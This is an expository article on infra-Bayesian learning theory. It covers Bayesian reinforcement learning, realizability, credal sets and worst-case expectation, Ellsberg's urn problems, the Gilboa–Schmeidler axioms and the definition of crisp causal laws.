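# Crisp causal laws: sets of environments as hypotheses in infra-Bayesian learning theory

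## Environments, priors and the assumption that the truth is among the hypotheses

Infra-Bayesianism modifies Bayesian reinforcement learning for agents that cannot describe their surroundings exactly. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed this mathematical theory of learning and decision-making as part of research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. A Bayesian agent starts with a list of candidate descriptions of the world, gives each one a probability, and revises those probabilities as it acts and observes. Each candidate is complete, meaning that it assigns a probability to everything that might happen next, whatever the agent does. Infra-Bayesianism lets a candidate be incomplete. In the simplest version, the candidate is a *crisp causal law*, which represents a set of complete descriptions without specifying which one is correct.

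Kosoy told the podcast AXRP that she took the idea of sets of probabilities from imprecise probability, which was already familiar in decision theory and mathematical economics. She said the main novelty was connecting it to reinforcement learning.

Nearly every concept in the new theory modifies a classical one, so the classical ones come first. The definitions here mostly follow *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism*, a 2025 tutorial that prepares readers for the theory.

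### Agents, environments and what happens when they meet

An agent interacts with its surroundings over an infinite sequence of time steps. At each step t = 0, 1, 2, … the agent picks an *action* from a finite set A and then receives an *observation* from a finite set O. A *history* is a finite sequence of these action–observation pairs, and a *destiny* is an infinite one.

A *policy* π is a rule that gives the agent's next action after each history. Policies are deterministic unless stated otherwise; a stochastic policy gives a probability distribution over actions. An *environment* μ is a rule that takes a history h and an action a and gives a probability distribution μ(· | h, a) over the next observation.

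A policy π and an environment μ together determine the probability of every finite history. If π would have chosen every action in the history, its probability is the product of the probabilities that μ gives to its observations. Otherwise, its probability is zero. These probabilities determine a unique probability distribution over destinies, written μ^π.

Take a bird in front of two levers. Lever 1 delivers seeds with probability 0.9 and lever 2 with probability 0.5, whatever happened before. So there are two actions and two observations (seeds, nothing), and four possible histories of length one. Suppose the bird's policy begins with lever 1. Then μ^π gives the first step these probabilities:

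| First action | First observation | Policy starts with lever 1 | Policy flips a fair coin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lever 1 | Seeds | 0.9 | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 |
| Lever 1 | Nothing | 0.1 | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 |
| Lever 2 | Seeds | 0 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| Lever 2 | Nothing | 0 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |

The probability of a longer history is the product of the probabilities of its successive outcomes. If the bird starts with lever 1, stays with a lever that gave seeds and switches after getting nothing, then the history "lever 1, nothing, lever 2, seeds" has probability 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05.

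The rewards from these levers don't depend on earlier pulls, but the definition allows an environment to depend on the past in any way. For example, a lever could give a reward half the time if the bird pulled it on the previous turn, and every time if not. The definition can therefore cover other agents who remember things.

An environment μ can also be viewed as a map from each policy π to a distribution μ^π over destinies. For an ordinary environment, this is just another way of writing the same object, but the definition of a crisp causal law builds on this form.

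### Loss and the best policy

Each step brings a *momentary loss* ℓ between 0 and 1, which may depend on the whole history so far. For the bird, ℓ is 0 when seeds arrive and 1 when they don't. The total loss of a destiny is

L_γ = (1 − γ)(ℓ₀ + γℓ₁ + γ²ℓ₂ + …),

where the *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1 (0 allowed, 1 not). The weights (1 − γ)γᵗ add up to 1, so the total loss also stays between 0 and 1. A small γ describes a famished bird that cares about the next few pulls. With γ close to 1, a seed a thousand pulls away counts nearly as much as one now, and the bird can afford to experiment.

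Pulling lever 1 forever has an expected total loss of 0.1 at every γ, and pulling lever 2 forever has 0.5. An *optimal policy* for μ is one with the lowest expected total loss under μ^π. When A and O are finite, a deterministic optimal policy always exists. *Proof Section to an Introduction to Reinforcement Learning*, the tutorial's companion, proves existence with a standard compactness argument. The policies form a compact space, and expected loss varies continuously over it because discounting gives the far future almost no weight. Randomising cannot lower the loss, since a stochastic policy is equivalent to a lottery over deterministic ones and its loss is an average of theirs.

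The set-up restricts what an agent can care about, because loss depends only on the agent's actions and observations. A reader of the tutorial objected that this probably excludes most humans, who still care about their children when blindfolded.

### From a prior to a single environment

So far the agent knows μ. An agent that doesn't know it holds a *prior*, written ζ: a list of environments μ₁, μ₂, … with a probability ζ(μᵢ) for each. One can picture someone drawing an environment from the list according to ζ and then letting it run. The observations that the agent should expect are

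μ_ζ(o | h, a) = Σᵢ ζ(μᵢ | h) · μᵢ(o | h, a).

Here ζ(μᵢ | h) is the posterior probability of μᵢ. By Bayes' rule, it equals the prior ζ(μᵢ) times the probability that μᵢ gives to the observations in h, given the actions in h, divided by the sum of these products over the whole list.

The formula takes a history and an action and returns a distribution over observations, so the *Bayes mixture* μ_ζ is itself an environment. It is as complete a description as the environments it mixes. An agent uncertain among a thousand environments is therefore formally in the same position as an agent certain of one slightly more complicated environment.

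The tutorial's example of the mixture comes from Marcus Hutter's book on universal artificial intelligence. In the environment HeavenHell, going left on the first step leads to heaven forever (loss 0 at every step) and going right leads to hell forever (loss 1 at every step). A second environment swaps the two. Suppose the prior gives HeavenHell probability 0.4 and the swapped version 0.6. Under the mixture, an agent that goes left sees heaven with probability 0.4. If it sees heaven, the posterior for HeavenHell is 0.4 × 1 / (0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0) = 1, and the mixture assigns heaven probability 1 from then on.

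A *Bayes-optimal* policy for ζ is an optimal policy for μ_ζ. In this case it goes right, with an expected loss of 0.4 against 0.6 for going left. But if HeavenHell is the true environment, this policy stays in hell forever.

### Regret, traps and learnability

Being good on average over a prior is a limited achievement, since an agent lives in one world and not in an ensemble of them. Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, uses this to argue for guarantees that hold in each environment separately. The usual yardstick is *regret*, the gap between what a policy loses in an environment and what the best policy for that environment would have lost:

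Reg(π, μ, γ) = E[L_γ under μ^π] − min over π′ of E[L_γ under μ^π′].

Regret is never negative. Its average over the prior, Σᵢ ζ(μᵢ) · Reg(π, μᵢ, γ), is the *Bayesian regret*. The subtracted term does not depend on π, so the policies that minimise Bayesian regret are exactly the Bayes-optimal ones.

No agent can have zero regret from the start, because learning takes time. We can reasonably require, though, that the loss from learning becomes negligible for a patient agent. A class of environments is *learnable* if a single family of policies π_γ, one for each discount factor γ, satisfies Reg(π_γ, μ, γ) → 0 as γ → 1 for every μ in the class.

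The environments with two levers of unknown payout rates form a learnable class. The bird pulls each lever n times and then stays with the one that paid more. The 2n trial pulls have a total discount weight of 1 − γ²ⁿ. If n grows without bound but slowly enough as γ approaches 1, both this weight and the chance of settling on a clearly worse lever go to 0.

HeavenHell and its swapped twin are not learnable together. A policy that goes left with probability p has regret 1 − p in HeavenHell and p in the twin. These regrets add up to 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more at every γ, even as γ approaches 1. Hell is a *trap*, a state that the agent cannot leave and that permanently keeps its regret away from zero. Real life has many traps, and Kosoy's example is jumping off a cliff.

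Learnability describes behavior in a limit, so a learnable class can still take very long to learn. Kosoy describes a terminal that rewards the agent only for typing a secret string of n bits and sends it back to the start after a wrong string. The environment has no traps, and a patient enough agent can try every string, so the class of all such terminals is learnable. But the agent will need to try about half of the 2ⁿ strings on average, even though the environment takes only a few lines to describe and the reward is about n keystrokes from any state.

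Infra-Bayesianism sets out to imitate a classical theorem about when Bayesian agents learn. Suppose a countable class of environments is learnable, meaning that some family of policies learns it, and a prior gives every member of the class positive probability. Then any family of Bayes-optimal policies for that prior learns the class. The theorem assumes little about the class beyond learnability. The tutorial proves it for discounted loss, and Hutter had earlier proved a version for rewards in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*.

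An environment's prior weight affects how strong the result is in that environment. By an inequality of Hutter's, translated from rewards into losses, the Bayes-optimal policy's regret in an environment with prior probability w is at most 1/w times the Bayesian regret of any other policy. If w is one in a million, the bound is weak but still goes to zero in the limit. There is no bound when w = 0, because the environment then doesn't contribute to the Bayesian regret, so a policy can do as badly as possible there and still be Bayes-optimal.

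### What realizability buys

*Realizability* is the assumption that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. For a countable list of hypotheses, this means that the true environment has positive prior probability, however small. Such a prior has a *grain of truth*.

The theorem on learnable classes guarantees low regret only in the listed environments, so it depends entirely on this assumption. Realizability also leads to accurate prediction, by a theorem that Blackwell and Dubins proved in 1962. Let Q be the true distribution over infinite sequences and P the agent's. Suppose every event with probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q. Then, with Q-probability one, the two forecasts of the future given the past so far merge, meaning that the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any single event shrinks to zero. This holds for events over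 the whole infinite future, not only for the next observation. QuantEcon's lecture *Merging of Opinions* gives a full proof.

The condition holds if the prior contains a grain of truth, meaning that the true environment μ has prior weight w > 0. For any policy π, let Q be μ^π and let P be μ_ζ^π, where μ_ζ is the mixture. Then P(E) ≥ w · Q(E) for every event E, so any event with positive probability under Q also has positive probability under P.

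The theorem covers only what happens under the policy the agent actually follows. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, the opening post of the tutorial's series, points this out in a footnote. A bird that never touches lever 1 may make good predictions about everything it sees and still be wrong about that lever forever. Merging alone is therefore not enough for good decisions, and we also need the theorem on learnable classes.

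Without the condition, merging can fail completely. QuantEcon describes pairs of distributions that agree about which finite histories can occur, but whose forecasts of the future stay at the maximum distance, 1, at every step. However much data the agent saw, it could not reject its hypotheses as impossible, and its forecast of the whole future would get no closer to the truth.

### Why the truth is not on the list

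A learner needs a restricted class of environments, even though including every environment would ensure that the true one is in the class. The no-free-lunch theorems of learning theory show, roughly, that an agent that rules nothing out beforehand cannot learn anything from data. A very inclusive class will also contain traps like HeavenHell and its twin. It is unclear whether a class narrow enough to use can still contain the real world.

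An agent's hypotheses almost certainly can't include the true environment, because the real world is too big. Appel and Kosoy (2025) note in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that an exact description of the world by states and fixed transition probabilities would need an astronomically large number of states. A family of distributions broad enough to include exact physical law would also be intractable, if only because the physical world involves far more computation than an agent inside it can perform. Kosoy's 2023 overview reaches the same conclusion by considering what the agent can compute. For an agent to come near its Bayes-optimal policy in a reasonable time, each of its hypotheses typically must have a near-optimal policy that is feasible to compute. This usually requires a hypothesis that takes little computation to simulate, unlike the physical world.

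Unlimited computing power would not remove the problem. AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, is defined without limits on computation and has a prior over all computable environments, with more weight on simpler ones. But AIXI is itself uncomputable, so a world that contains a second AIXI is not a computable environment, and the first AIXI's prior does not include it.

Even in a small and tidy world, an agent cannot contain an exact model of something more complex than itself. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* calls this *irreflexivity*. A Bayesian agent has to work with all of its hypotheses, so each must take less computation than the agent as a whole, and the agent does not fit into its own hypothesis space. A commenter on the post disputes that learning always requires exact simulation. Kosoy also argued on AXRP, without appealing to complexity, that nobody can give an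 agent a correct prediction of what it will do, because the agent might read the prediction and do the opposite.

The problem arises wherever the environment includes the agent or anything like it. An AI system runs on hardware that is part of the world, so a full model of the world would include a model of the system. An agent that plans to modify itself needs some model of itself, and that model will be imperfect. If Alice simulates Bob while Bob simulates Alice, the simulation never ends. Game theorists call this last case the grain-of-truth problem, a name that Kosoy traces to Kalai and Lehrer. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proposed a solution in which every agent can consult a "reflective oracle", a device that answers questions about what agents with access to it will do. Kosoy objects that there are many such oracles and the agents all have to use the same one, so somebody must in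 effect have designed them to fit each other.

### A coin that the agent has misjudged

A false assumption might still be harmless. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* explores this with an agent that watches an endless series of coin flips and has no influence on them. The agent assumes that the flips are independent, with the same unknown probability p of heads each time, and that all values of p are equally likely. If h of the first N flips came up heads, Bayes' rule then gives the next flip a probability of heads equal to

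∫ p · pʰ(1 − p)ᴺ⁻ʰ dp / ∫ pʰ(1 − p)ᴺ⁻ʰ dp = (h + 1)/(N + 2),

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. This is Laplace's rule of succession.

Suppose first that the coin is an ordinary biased coin. By the law of large numbers, h/N tends to the true bias, and so does the agent's prediction. The post counts this prior as correctly specified, but the prior does not strictly meet the post's own definition. The post defines a prior as misspecified when the truth has probability zero, and a uniform prior over p gives probability zero to each exact value of p. The theorem of Blackwell and Dubins does not apply either, for the same reason. QuantEcon gives the example of a coin with bias 0.65. The event that the long-run frequency of heads is exactly 0.65 has probability one under the coin and zero under the agent's mixture, so their forecasts of the infinite future never merge. The forecast for the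 next flip does converge, which is enough for most purposes.

Now suppose the coin strictly alternates between heads and tails. No hypothesis on the agent's list resembles this. The prediction settles at 1/2, which is the closest that any coin with independent flips can come. The agent misses a simple pattern, but the approximation is usable because the agent gets the long-run frequency right and will not overpay for bets on either side.

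Finally, suppose the outcomes come in runs that double in length: one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. At the end of each run, Laplace's rule gives the following.

| Run just ended | Flips so far | Flips with this outcome | Probability that the next flip repeats it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 head | 1 | 1 | 2/3 ≈ 0.667 |
| 2 tails | 3 | 2 | 3/5 = 0.600 |
| 4 heads | 7 | 5 | 6/9 ≈ 0.667 |
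| 8 tails | 15 | 10 | 11/17 ≈ 0.647 |
| 16 heads | 31 | 21 | 22/33 ≈ 0.667 |
| 32 tails | 63 | 42 | 43/65 ≈ 0.662 |

The 2/3 comes from a geometric series. When a run of length 2ᵏ ends, there have been 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ᵏ = 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1 flips. The outcome of that run also filled every second run before it, so it has come up 2ᵏ + 2ᵏ⁻² + 2ᵏ⁻⁴ + … times. Each term is a quarter of the one before, and the sum is close to (4/3) · 2ᵏ. Dividing by the roughly 2 · 2ᵏ flips so far gives 2/3. (With the +1 and +2 of Laplace's rule it is exactly 2/3 after every run of heads, and slightly less after tails.)

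The next run has length 2ᵏ⁺¹, one flip more than all the earlier runs combined, and the favoured outcome never occurs in it. The agent needs about a third of that run to lower its forecast for that outcome to 1/2. By the end of the run the forecast has fallen to about 1/3, so the agent gives the other outcome a probability of about 2/3, but that outcome never occurs in the following run. The forecast swings between these values forever, and each stretch in which it favours the wrong outcome is twice as long as the one before.

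How much this hurts depends on what the agent has to decide. If it can place a new even-money bet on the likelier side before every flip, it loses for the first third of each run and wins for the remaining two thirds, so it comes out ahead. If it has to pick a side at the end of each run and keep to it through the next, it loses every flip. The agent's forecasts are the same in both cases, but it has no theorem for determining beforehand whether acting on them is safe. Kosoy mentioned on AXRP that some guarantees still hold under misspecification when the environment is ergodic, which roughly means that it settles into a stable statistical pattern, but she thinks realistic environments don't do this. The doubling runs never settle, because the overall frequency of heads keeps moving between about 1/3 and 2/3.

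### What a complete description forces the agent to believe

Kosoy argued on AXRP that a Bayesian agent is dogmatic about how much computation the world can involve. Every environment among the agent's hypotheses is one it has enough computing power to compute. Its prior therefore gives probability one to the claim that the world requires no more computation than the agent can perform, and no observation can overturn a belief held with probability one. Adding more environments of the same kind does not change that belief.

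An agent in a world too complex for it may still know something useful. Suppose it observes an endless string of bits in which every second bit is 0, while the other bits follow no rule that any computer could work out. "Every second bit is 0" is a short, true and learnable statement, and an agent could use it. A Bayesian agent cannot believe only that, because each environment on its list also assigns probabilities to the other bits, and so does any mixture of those environments. To keep the part it can know, the agent would need a hypothesis that makes no claim about the rest, and a complete environment cannot be such a hypothesis.

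## Credal sets and worst-case expectation

An agent that knows only that every second bit is 0 can represent its belief as the set of all probability distributions that agree with this, without giving them weights. It can still make decisions by judging each option under the distribution in the set that is least favourable to that option.

### Closed and convex sets of distributions

A *credal set* over a space X is a nonempty, closed, convex set of probability distributions over X, which means that it contains its limit points and every mixture of its members. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, write □X for the collection of all credal sets over X. They credit Isaac Levi with the term and Peter Walley's 1991 book with a general theory of imprecise probability built around such sets.

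The simplest interesting case has two outcomes, such as drawing a red ball or a black one. The probability of red determines the distribution, so each distribution corresponds to a point in [0,1]. The interval [0, 1/4] is a credal set. The interval (0,1) is not, because it isn't closed. It contains points arbitrarily close to 0 and 1 but not 0 or 1 themselves. The union of [0, 1/4] and [3/4, 1] is closed but isn't a credal set either, because it isn't convex. An even mixture of 1/4 and 3/4 is 1/2, which is in neither interval. The credal sets here are exactly the closed intervals, from single points, which represent ordinary probabilities, to [0,1], which represents complete ignorance.

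The distributions over bit strings under which every second bit is 0 with probability one also form a credal set, because mixtures and limits of such distributions have the same property.

### Knightian uncertainty

An agent has *Knightian uncertainty* about possibilities to which it assigns no probabilities. The term comes from the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished "unmeasurable uncertainty" from "risk", which numerical probabilities can represent.

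Knightian uncertainty differs from low confidence in a probability. Suppose an urn holds 100 balls, each red or black, in an unknown proportion. One person considers all 101 possible compositions equally likely. These average to a probability of 1/2 for red, so he values a single bet on red as he would a bet on a fair coin. His doubts about the composition matter only if he sees several draws, because he will then revise that probability quickly. A person with Knightian uncertainty assigns no weights to the compositions, so she cannot average them. Her probability that the next ball is red is the whole interval [0,1]. If she learns that at most 25 balls are red, it becomes [0, 1/4].

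Convexity is natural here because, if she thinks two compositions are possible and has no idea how the urn was filled, whoever filled it may have tossed a coin to choose between them.

Knight compared a man who knows the proportions in an urn with one who doesn't. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) quotes his conclusion that, if it came to a wager, the ignorant man would have to act as if the chances were equal. The distinction between known and unknown chances would then make no difference to what anyone does. Kenneth Arrow had doubted in 1951 that the distinction was much use. Ellsberg looked for a choice in which it does make a difference.

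### Worst-case expectation

For a loss L and a credal set κ, the *worst-case expectation* is the highest expected loss over the set:

E_κ[L] = max over P in κ of E_P[L].

The worst-case expectation of a reward is the lowest expected reward over the distributions in the credal set κ. The agent picks the option with the highest worst-case expectation. This is less pessimistic than judging each option by its worst outcome. A bet on a fair coin can lose, but if κ contains only the fair coin's distribution, the bet's worst-case expectation equals its ordinary expectation.

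A set of distributions can be made closed and convex without changing its worst-case expected loss. Adding a mixture αQ + (1 − α)R of two members cannot raise the worst case, because the mixture's expected loss, αE_Q[L] + (1 − α)E_R[L], is an average of the two members' expected losses and so cannot exceed the larger one. If L is continuous, adding limit points cannot raise it either, because their expected losses are limits of those already in the set. Limit points only ensure that the set has a worst member. For example, if the loss is 1 for red and 0 for black, and the probability of red ranges over (0,1), the expected losses approach 1 without reaching it, and adding the endpoint 1 supplies the maximum. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, concludes that a set and its *closed convex hull*, the smallest closed convex set containing it, are equivalent for all practical purposes.

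With repeated draws, though, the hull is harmless if the agent takes it over complete sequences of events, but it can change the worst case if the agent takes it over single draws. Suppose that p is either at most 1/4 or at least 3/4, and that someone draws two balls with replacement. The two balls match with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is at least 5/8 for every such p, so every mixture of these distributions over *pairs* of draws also gives at least 5/8. But if the agent takes the hull over single draws, p = 1/2 becomes possible, and two draws from that urn match only half the time.

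### Two urns and four prices

The rest of this section uses rewards. In Ellsberg's thought experiment, one urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and another contains 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. There are four bets, one for each urn and colour, and each pays $100 if a ball drawn from that urn has that colour. In Kosoy's version, people name a price for each bet. They usually give the two bets on the known urn the same price, and the two on the unknown urn a lower one. For example, the prices might be $50 for each bet on the known urn and $40 for each bet on the unknown urn.

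No prior fits these prices. If q is the probability of drawing red from the unknown urn, the red bet has an expected value of 100q and the black bet 100(1 − q), so their prices must add up to 100. Here they add up to 80. The argument also works if the colours aren't treated alike. The prices for the known urn must also add up to 100, so the lower one is at most 50. If both bets on the unknown urn cost less than that lower price, their prices add up to less than 100, which no q allows.

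If the belief about the unknown urn is that the probability of red lies in the interval [1/2 − t, 1/2 + t], with t between 0 and 1/2, then the worst distribution for the red bet is the lower end, and the bet is worth 100(1/2 − t) dollars. The worst distribution for the black bet is the upper end, where black has probability 1/2 − t, so the black bet is worth the same amount. Both prices can fall below $50 because each bet has its own worst distribution. With t = 0.1, each price is $40. For the known urn, the interval shrinks to the point 1/2 and each price is $50.

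The interval also makes the buying price differ from the selling price. Someone who sells the red bet may have to pay out $100 with a probability as high as 0.6, so she asks for at least $60. Between $40 and $60 she neither buys nor sells. A Bayesian has one price for the bet, and at any other price he wants to either buy or sell it.

A number like t can be derived from Ellsberg's own rule, which uses a best-estimate distribution and a degree of confidence ρ in it. The value of a bet is ρ times its expectation under the estimate, plus 1 − ρ times its worst-case expectation over all the distributions that seem reasonable. If the estimate is 1/2 and every composition seems reasonable, each bet is worth 100 · ρ/2. This is the worst-case value for the interval with t = (1 − ρ)/2, so a confidence of 0.8 gives the $40 price.

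Ellsberg gathered his evidence informally, by asking people hypothetical questions and having them reflect. Most preferred the known urn for both colours, and a small minority preferred the unknown one. The pattern changed little when they first saw one red and one black ball from the unknown urn. Some, including Paul Samuelson and Gerard Debreu, kept to Leonard Savage's axioms, which imply a single prior. Others, including Savage himself, violated the axioms and stood by their choices after thinking it over. So these preferences are not just careless mistakes, but they may still be irrational.

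Ellsberg did not let people choose colour and urn freely, and noted that they could otherwise toss a coin to pick the colour. If the coin is independent of the ball, tossing it wins with probability 1/2 whatever the urn contains, so the bet is worth $50 when either colour alone is worth $40. Randomising never helps a Bayesian, but as Kosoy points out, it can help an agent with a credal set. The worst-case rule works like a two-player game in which an opponent picks the distribution, and a coin toss can prevent the opponent from tailoring that distribution to the agent's choice of colour. The opponent is hypothetical and only represents caution about the Knightian part of the uncertainty.

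### A predictor that chooses the question

*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* describes a game in which a predictor called Omega chooses adversarially. Omega has two yes-no questions, Q₁ and Q₂, and the four possible pairs of true answers are equally likely. In each round Omega asks one of the questions, and the other player can bet on yes, bet on no or refuse. A correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1. Omega is good at predicting both the true answers and the player's bets.

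Bob, a Bayesian, hears a question and assigns probability q to yes. Betting yes is then worth 1.1q − (1 − q) = 2.1q − 1 to him, and betting no is worth 1.1(1 − q) − q = 1.1 − 2.1q. These values add up to 0.1 for every q, so at least one of them is 0.05 or more, and Bob bets. Treating the offer as a sign that Omega knows something may change q, but no q makes both bets unattractive.

Suppose Bob would answer yes to either question. Omega can then do this:

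| True answers to Q₁ and Q₂ | Probability | Omega asks | Bob's payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes, yes | 1/4 | Either | +1.10 |
| Yes, no | 1/4 | Q₂ | −1.00 |
| No, yes | 1/4 | Q₁ | −1.00 |
| No, no | 1/4 | Either | −1.00 |

Bob expects to gain at least 5 cents a round, but he loses 47.5 cents on average (1.1/4 − 3/4 = −0.475). Any other pair of answers would do equally badly, because he would still be right about both questions only a quarter of the time.

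The post calls this a *Dutch book*, a series of bets that look acceptable in advance but guarantee a loss. The term is a little loose here, because in a classical Dutch book the bookmaker needs no knowledge of the facts and profits however they turn out, whereas Omega knows more than Bob and profits reliably only over many rounds.

To avoid losing, Bob would have to drop the causal assumption that his bet has no influence on the true answer. He could then believe in an environment where a bet on either side is wrong with probability 3/4, and he would refuse to bet. That environment predicts his winnings correctly, but only because betting yes in it tends to make the answer no. So the game defeats Bayesians whose hypotheses all respect ordinary causation, though a Bayesian with this environment in his prior could learn to stop betting.

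Ingrid, the infra-Bayesian player, keeps the causal assumption. Her credal set contains every joint distribution over the two answers and Omega's choice of question in which each pair of answers has probability 1/4. The set places no restriction on how Omega chooses. If Ingrid plans to bet yes on both questions, her expected payoff ranges from −0.475, when Omega behaves as in the table, to 0.575, when Omega asks a question she gets right whenever possible. The worst case is also −0.475 for the other three plans that bet on both questions. A plan that bets on only one question has a slightly lower worst case, −0.5, because Omega can ask that question exactly when the bet would lose, which is half the time. Refusing both bets is worth 0 under every distribution in the set, so Ingrid refuses both.

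None of the distributions in Ingrid's set depends on her bets. Omega's ability to predict her affects the calculation only because each plan has a different worst distribution.

If Ingrid could toss a coin after hearing the question, and Omega could not foresee the toss, she would be right half the time and earn 5 cents a round on average. Refusing is therefore best only among deterministic plans, or against an Omega that can also predict the coin. Infra-Bayesian theory usually assumes deterministic policies and treats a random number generator as part of the environment, where it may be biased or predictable.

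Ingrid's caution can also make her miss out on winnings. If Omega picked its questions at random, she could make 5 cents a round by betting, but a belief consisting of this one set gives her no reason to find out whether it does. She needs several hypotheses and a prior over them to have such a reason.

### Axioms for the worst case

Choosing by the worst case can look like arbitrary pessimism. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, derived the rule from conditions on a person's preferences, and Gilboa and Schmeidler published the result in a journal in 1989. The preferences are over *acts*. An act specifies, for each possible state of the world, a lottery over outcomes. A *constant* act gives the same lottery in every state. To mix two acts, one mixes their lotteries state by state. In words, the axioms are:

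1. **Weak order.** The person can compare any two acts, and the comparisons are transitive.
2. **Certainty-independence.** One act is better than another exactly when it stays better after both are mixed, in the same proportion, with the same constant act.
3. **Continuity.** If f is better than g and g is better than h, then some mixture of f and h is better than g, and some other mixture of them is worse than g.
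4. **Monotonicity.** If f gives at least as good a lottery as g in every state, then f is at least as good as g.
5. **Uncertainty aversion.** If two acts are equally good, any mixture of them is at least as good as either.
6. **Non-degeneracy.** The person is not indifferent between all acts.

The first five axioms hold exactly when, for some utility function and some nonempty closed convex set C of probability distributions, the person ranks acts by their lowest expected utility over C. Adding the sixth axiom makes C unique.

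The list departs from Savage's theory in its certainty-independence axiom. Savage relies on the *sure-thing principle*, under which changing an outcome that two acts share on some event should not affect which act is better. The usual counterpart for lotteries is full independence, which allows mixing with any act. Gilboa and Schmeidler object that full independence ignores hedging.

For the unknown urn, the red bet and the black bet are each worth $40. Full independence requires them to stay equally good when each is mixed evenly with the black bet. Mixing the black bet with itself changes nothing, so it is still worth $40. But mixing the red bet with the black bet gives a half chance of $100 whichever ball is drawn, which is worth $50, so full independence fails. The weaker axiom still holds because it covers only mixtures with constant acts, which pay the same in every state and so cannot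 hedge.

Ellsberg had a second urn problem aimed directly at the sure-thing principle. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. The possible distributions over red, black and yellow are (1/3, λ, 2/3 − λ), with λ anywhere from 0 to 2/3. Bets of $100 then have these values:

| Winning colours | Worst λ | Worst-case expectation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Red | Any | $33.33 |
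| Black | 0 | $0 |
| Red or yellow | 2/3 | $33.33 |
| Black or yellow | Any | $66.67 |

A bet on red beats a bet on black, but "black or yellow" beats "red or yellow". This was also the most common pattern among the people he asked. The last two bets are the first two with a $100 prize for yellow added to each, so under the sure-thing principle the order should not have changed.

Anyone who finds the sure-thing principle compelling will still reject the rule, but the theorem shows how little of expected utility theory must be given up to adopt it. The rule also does not depend on lotteries, since Ozdenoren and co-authors later gave axioms for it in Savage's setting.

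The axioms don't limit how wide C should be, because C only summarises one person's preferences. Gilboa and Schmeidler also mention another reading, in which C is the set of distributions that are actually possible in a statistical problem. The theorem then supports the minimax rule that Abraham Wald recommended in 1950 for problems where no prior exists or the experimenter doesn't know it. Infra-Bayesianism uses credal sets in this second way, as hypotheses about how the world may behave.

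## What a crisp causal law is

Ingrid could describe her game with Omega by a single credal set because her bets didn't affect any of the distributions in it. But most agents influence what happens to them. The bird gets different seeds from different levers, so a hypothesis about its levers has to specify a credal set for each policy the bird might follow. A crisp causal law is a hypothesis of this kind whose credal sets all come from one set of environments.

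### From a set of environments to a law

Start with any nonempty set E of environments and a policy π. If π interacts with an environment μ in E, the result is the distribution μ^π over destinies. Repeating this for every member of E gives a set of distributions, {μ^π : μ in E}. This set may have gaps or lack some of its limit points, so the last step fills them in:

Λ_E(π) = the closed convex hull of {μ^π : μ in E}.

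This is a credal set over destinies. The same construction works for every policy, so Λ_E is a map from policies to credal sets. A *crisp causal law* is any map Λ from policies to credal sets over destinies that equals Λ_E for some set E of environments. The set E then *generates* Λ.

The hull doesn't change the worst case, for the reason given in the last section. For a continuous loss such as L_γ, the worst-case expected loss over Λ_E(π) is the supremum of π's expected loss over the environments in E.

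For example, let the actions be a₀ and a₁ and the observations o₀ and o₁. After a₀ on the first step, environment μ₁ gives o₀ with probability 1/12, and μ₂ gives it with certainty. Take a policy π that starts with a₀. The first step then looks like this:

| First step | Under μ₁^π | Under μ₂^π | Under the mixtures of both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a₀, o₀ | 1/12 | 1 | Anything from 1/12 to 1 |
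| a₀, o₁ | 11/12 | 0 | Anything from 0 to 11/12 |
| a₁, either observation | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the first step, Λ_E(π) is the line segment between μ₁^π and μ₂^π. A policy that starts with a₁ has its own segment. If o₀ follows a₁ with probability 1/2 under μ₁ and 1/4 under μ₂, then the probability of o₀ ranges from 1/4 to 1/2 along that segment.

These segments don't determine what happens later. Suppose that μ₁ and μ₂ keep the same probabilities on every step, whatever happened before, and that π always plays a₀. The probability that exactly one of the first two observations is o₀ is then 2 · (1/12) · (11/12) = 22/144 under μ₁ and 0 under μ₂, so no distribution in Λ_E(π) gives this event a probability above 22/144.

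If E is instead the set of all environments in which the probability of o₀ after a₀ stays between 1/12 and 1 but may change with the history, the first step has the same segment as before. But one of the new environments gives o₀ with probability 1/12 at the first step, then with certainty if the first observation was o₁ and with probability 1/12 if it was o₀. In this environment, exactly one o₀ appears over the two steps with probability 11/12 + (1/12) · (11/12) = 143/144.

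The smaller set describes an unknown quantity that stays fixed, and the larger set describes one that can change at every step, even in response to what the agent does. Whoever writes down the hypothesis has to decide between them. (Laws built from state-based models usually allow the change.)

### The name

*Crisp* means that each Λ(π) is a set of ordinary probability distributions. The general theory also allows sets of scaled measures with constant offsets, which are useful when an agent updates on an observation.

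*Causal* refers to the generating set. Every possibility the hypothesis allows is an environment, which responds to the agent's past actions but not to the rule the agent used to choose them.

A *law* here constrains what happens without fully determining it. Examples are "every second bit is 0" and conservation laws in physics.

In their early work, Kosoy and Appel used the term *belief function*, which covered more than crisp causal laws. It also included maps with offsets and maps that no set of environments generates. The term already had a different meaning in Dempster–Shafer theory, where a belief function assigns degrees of belief to events.

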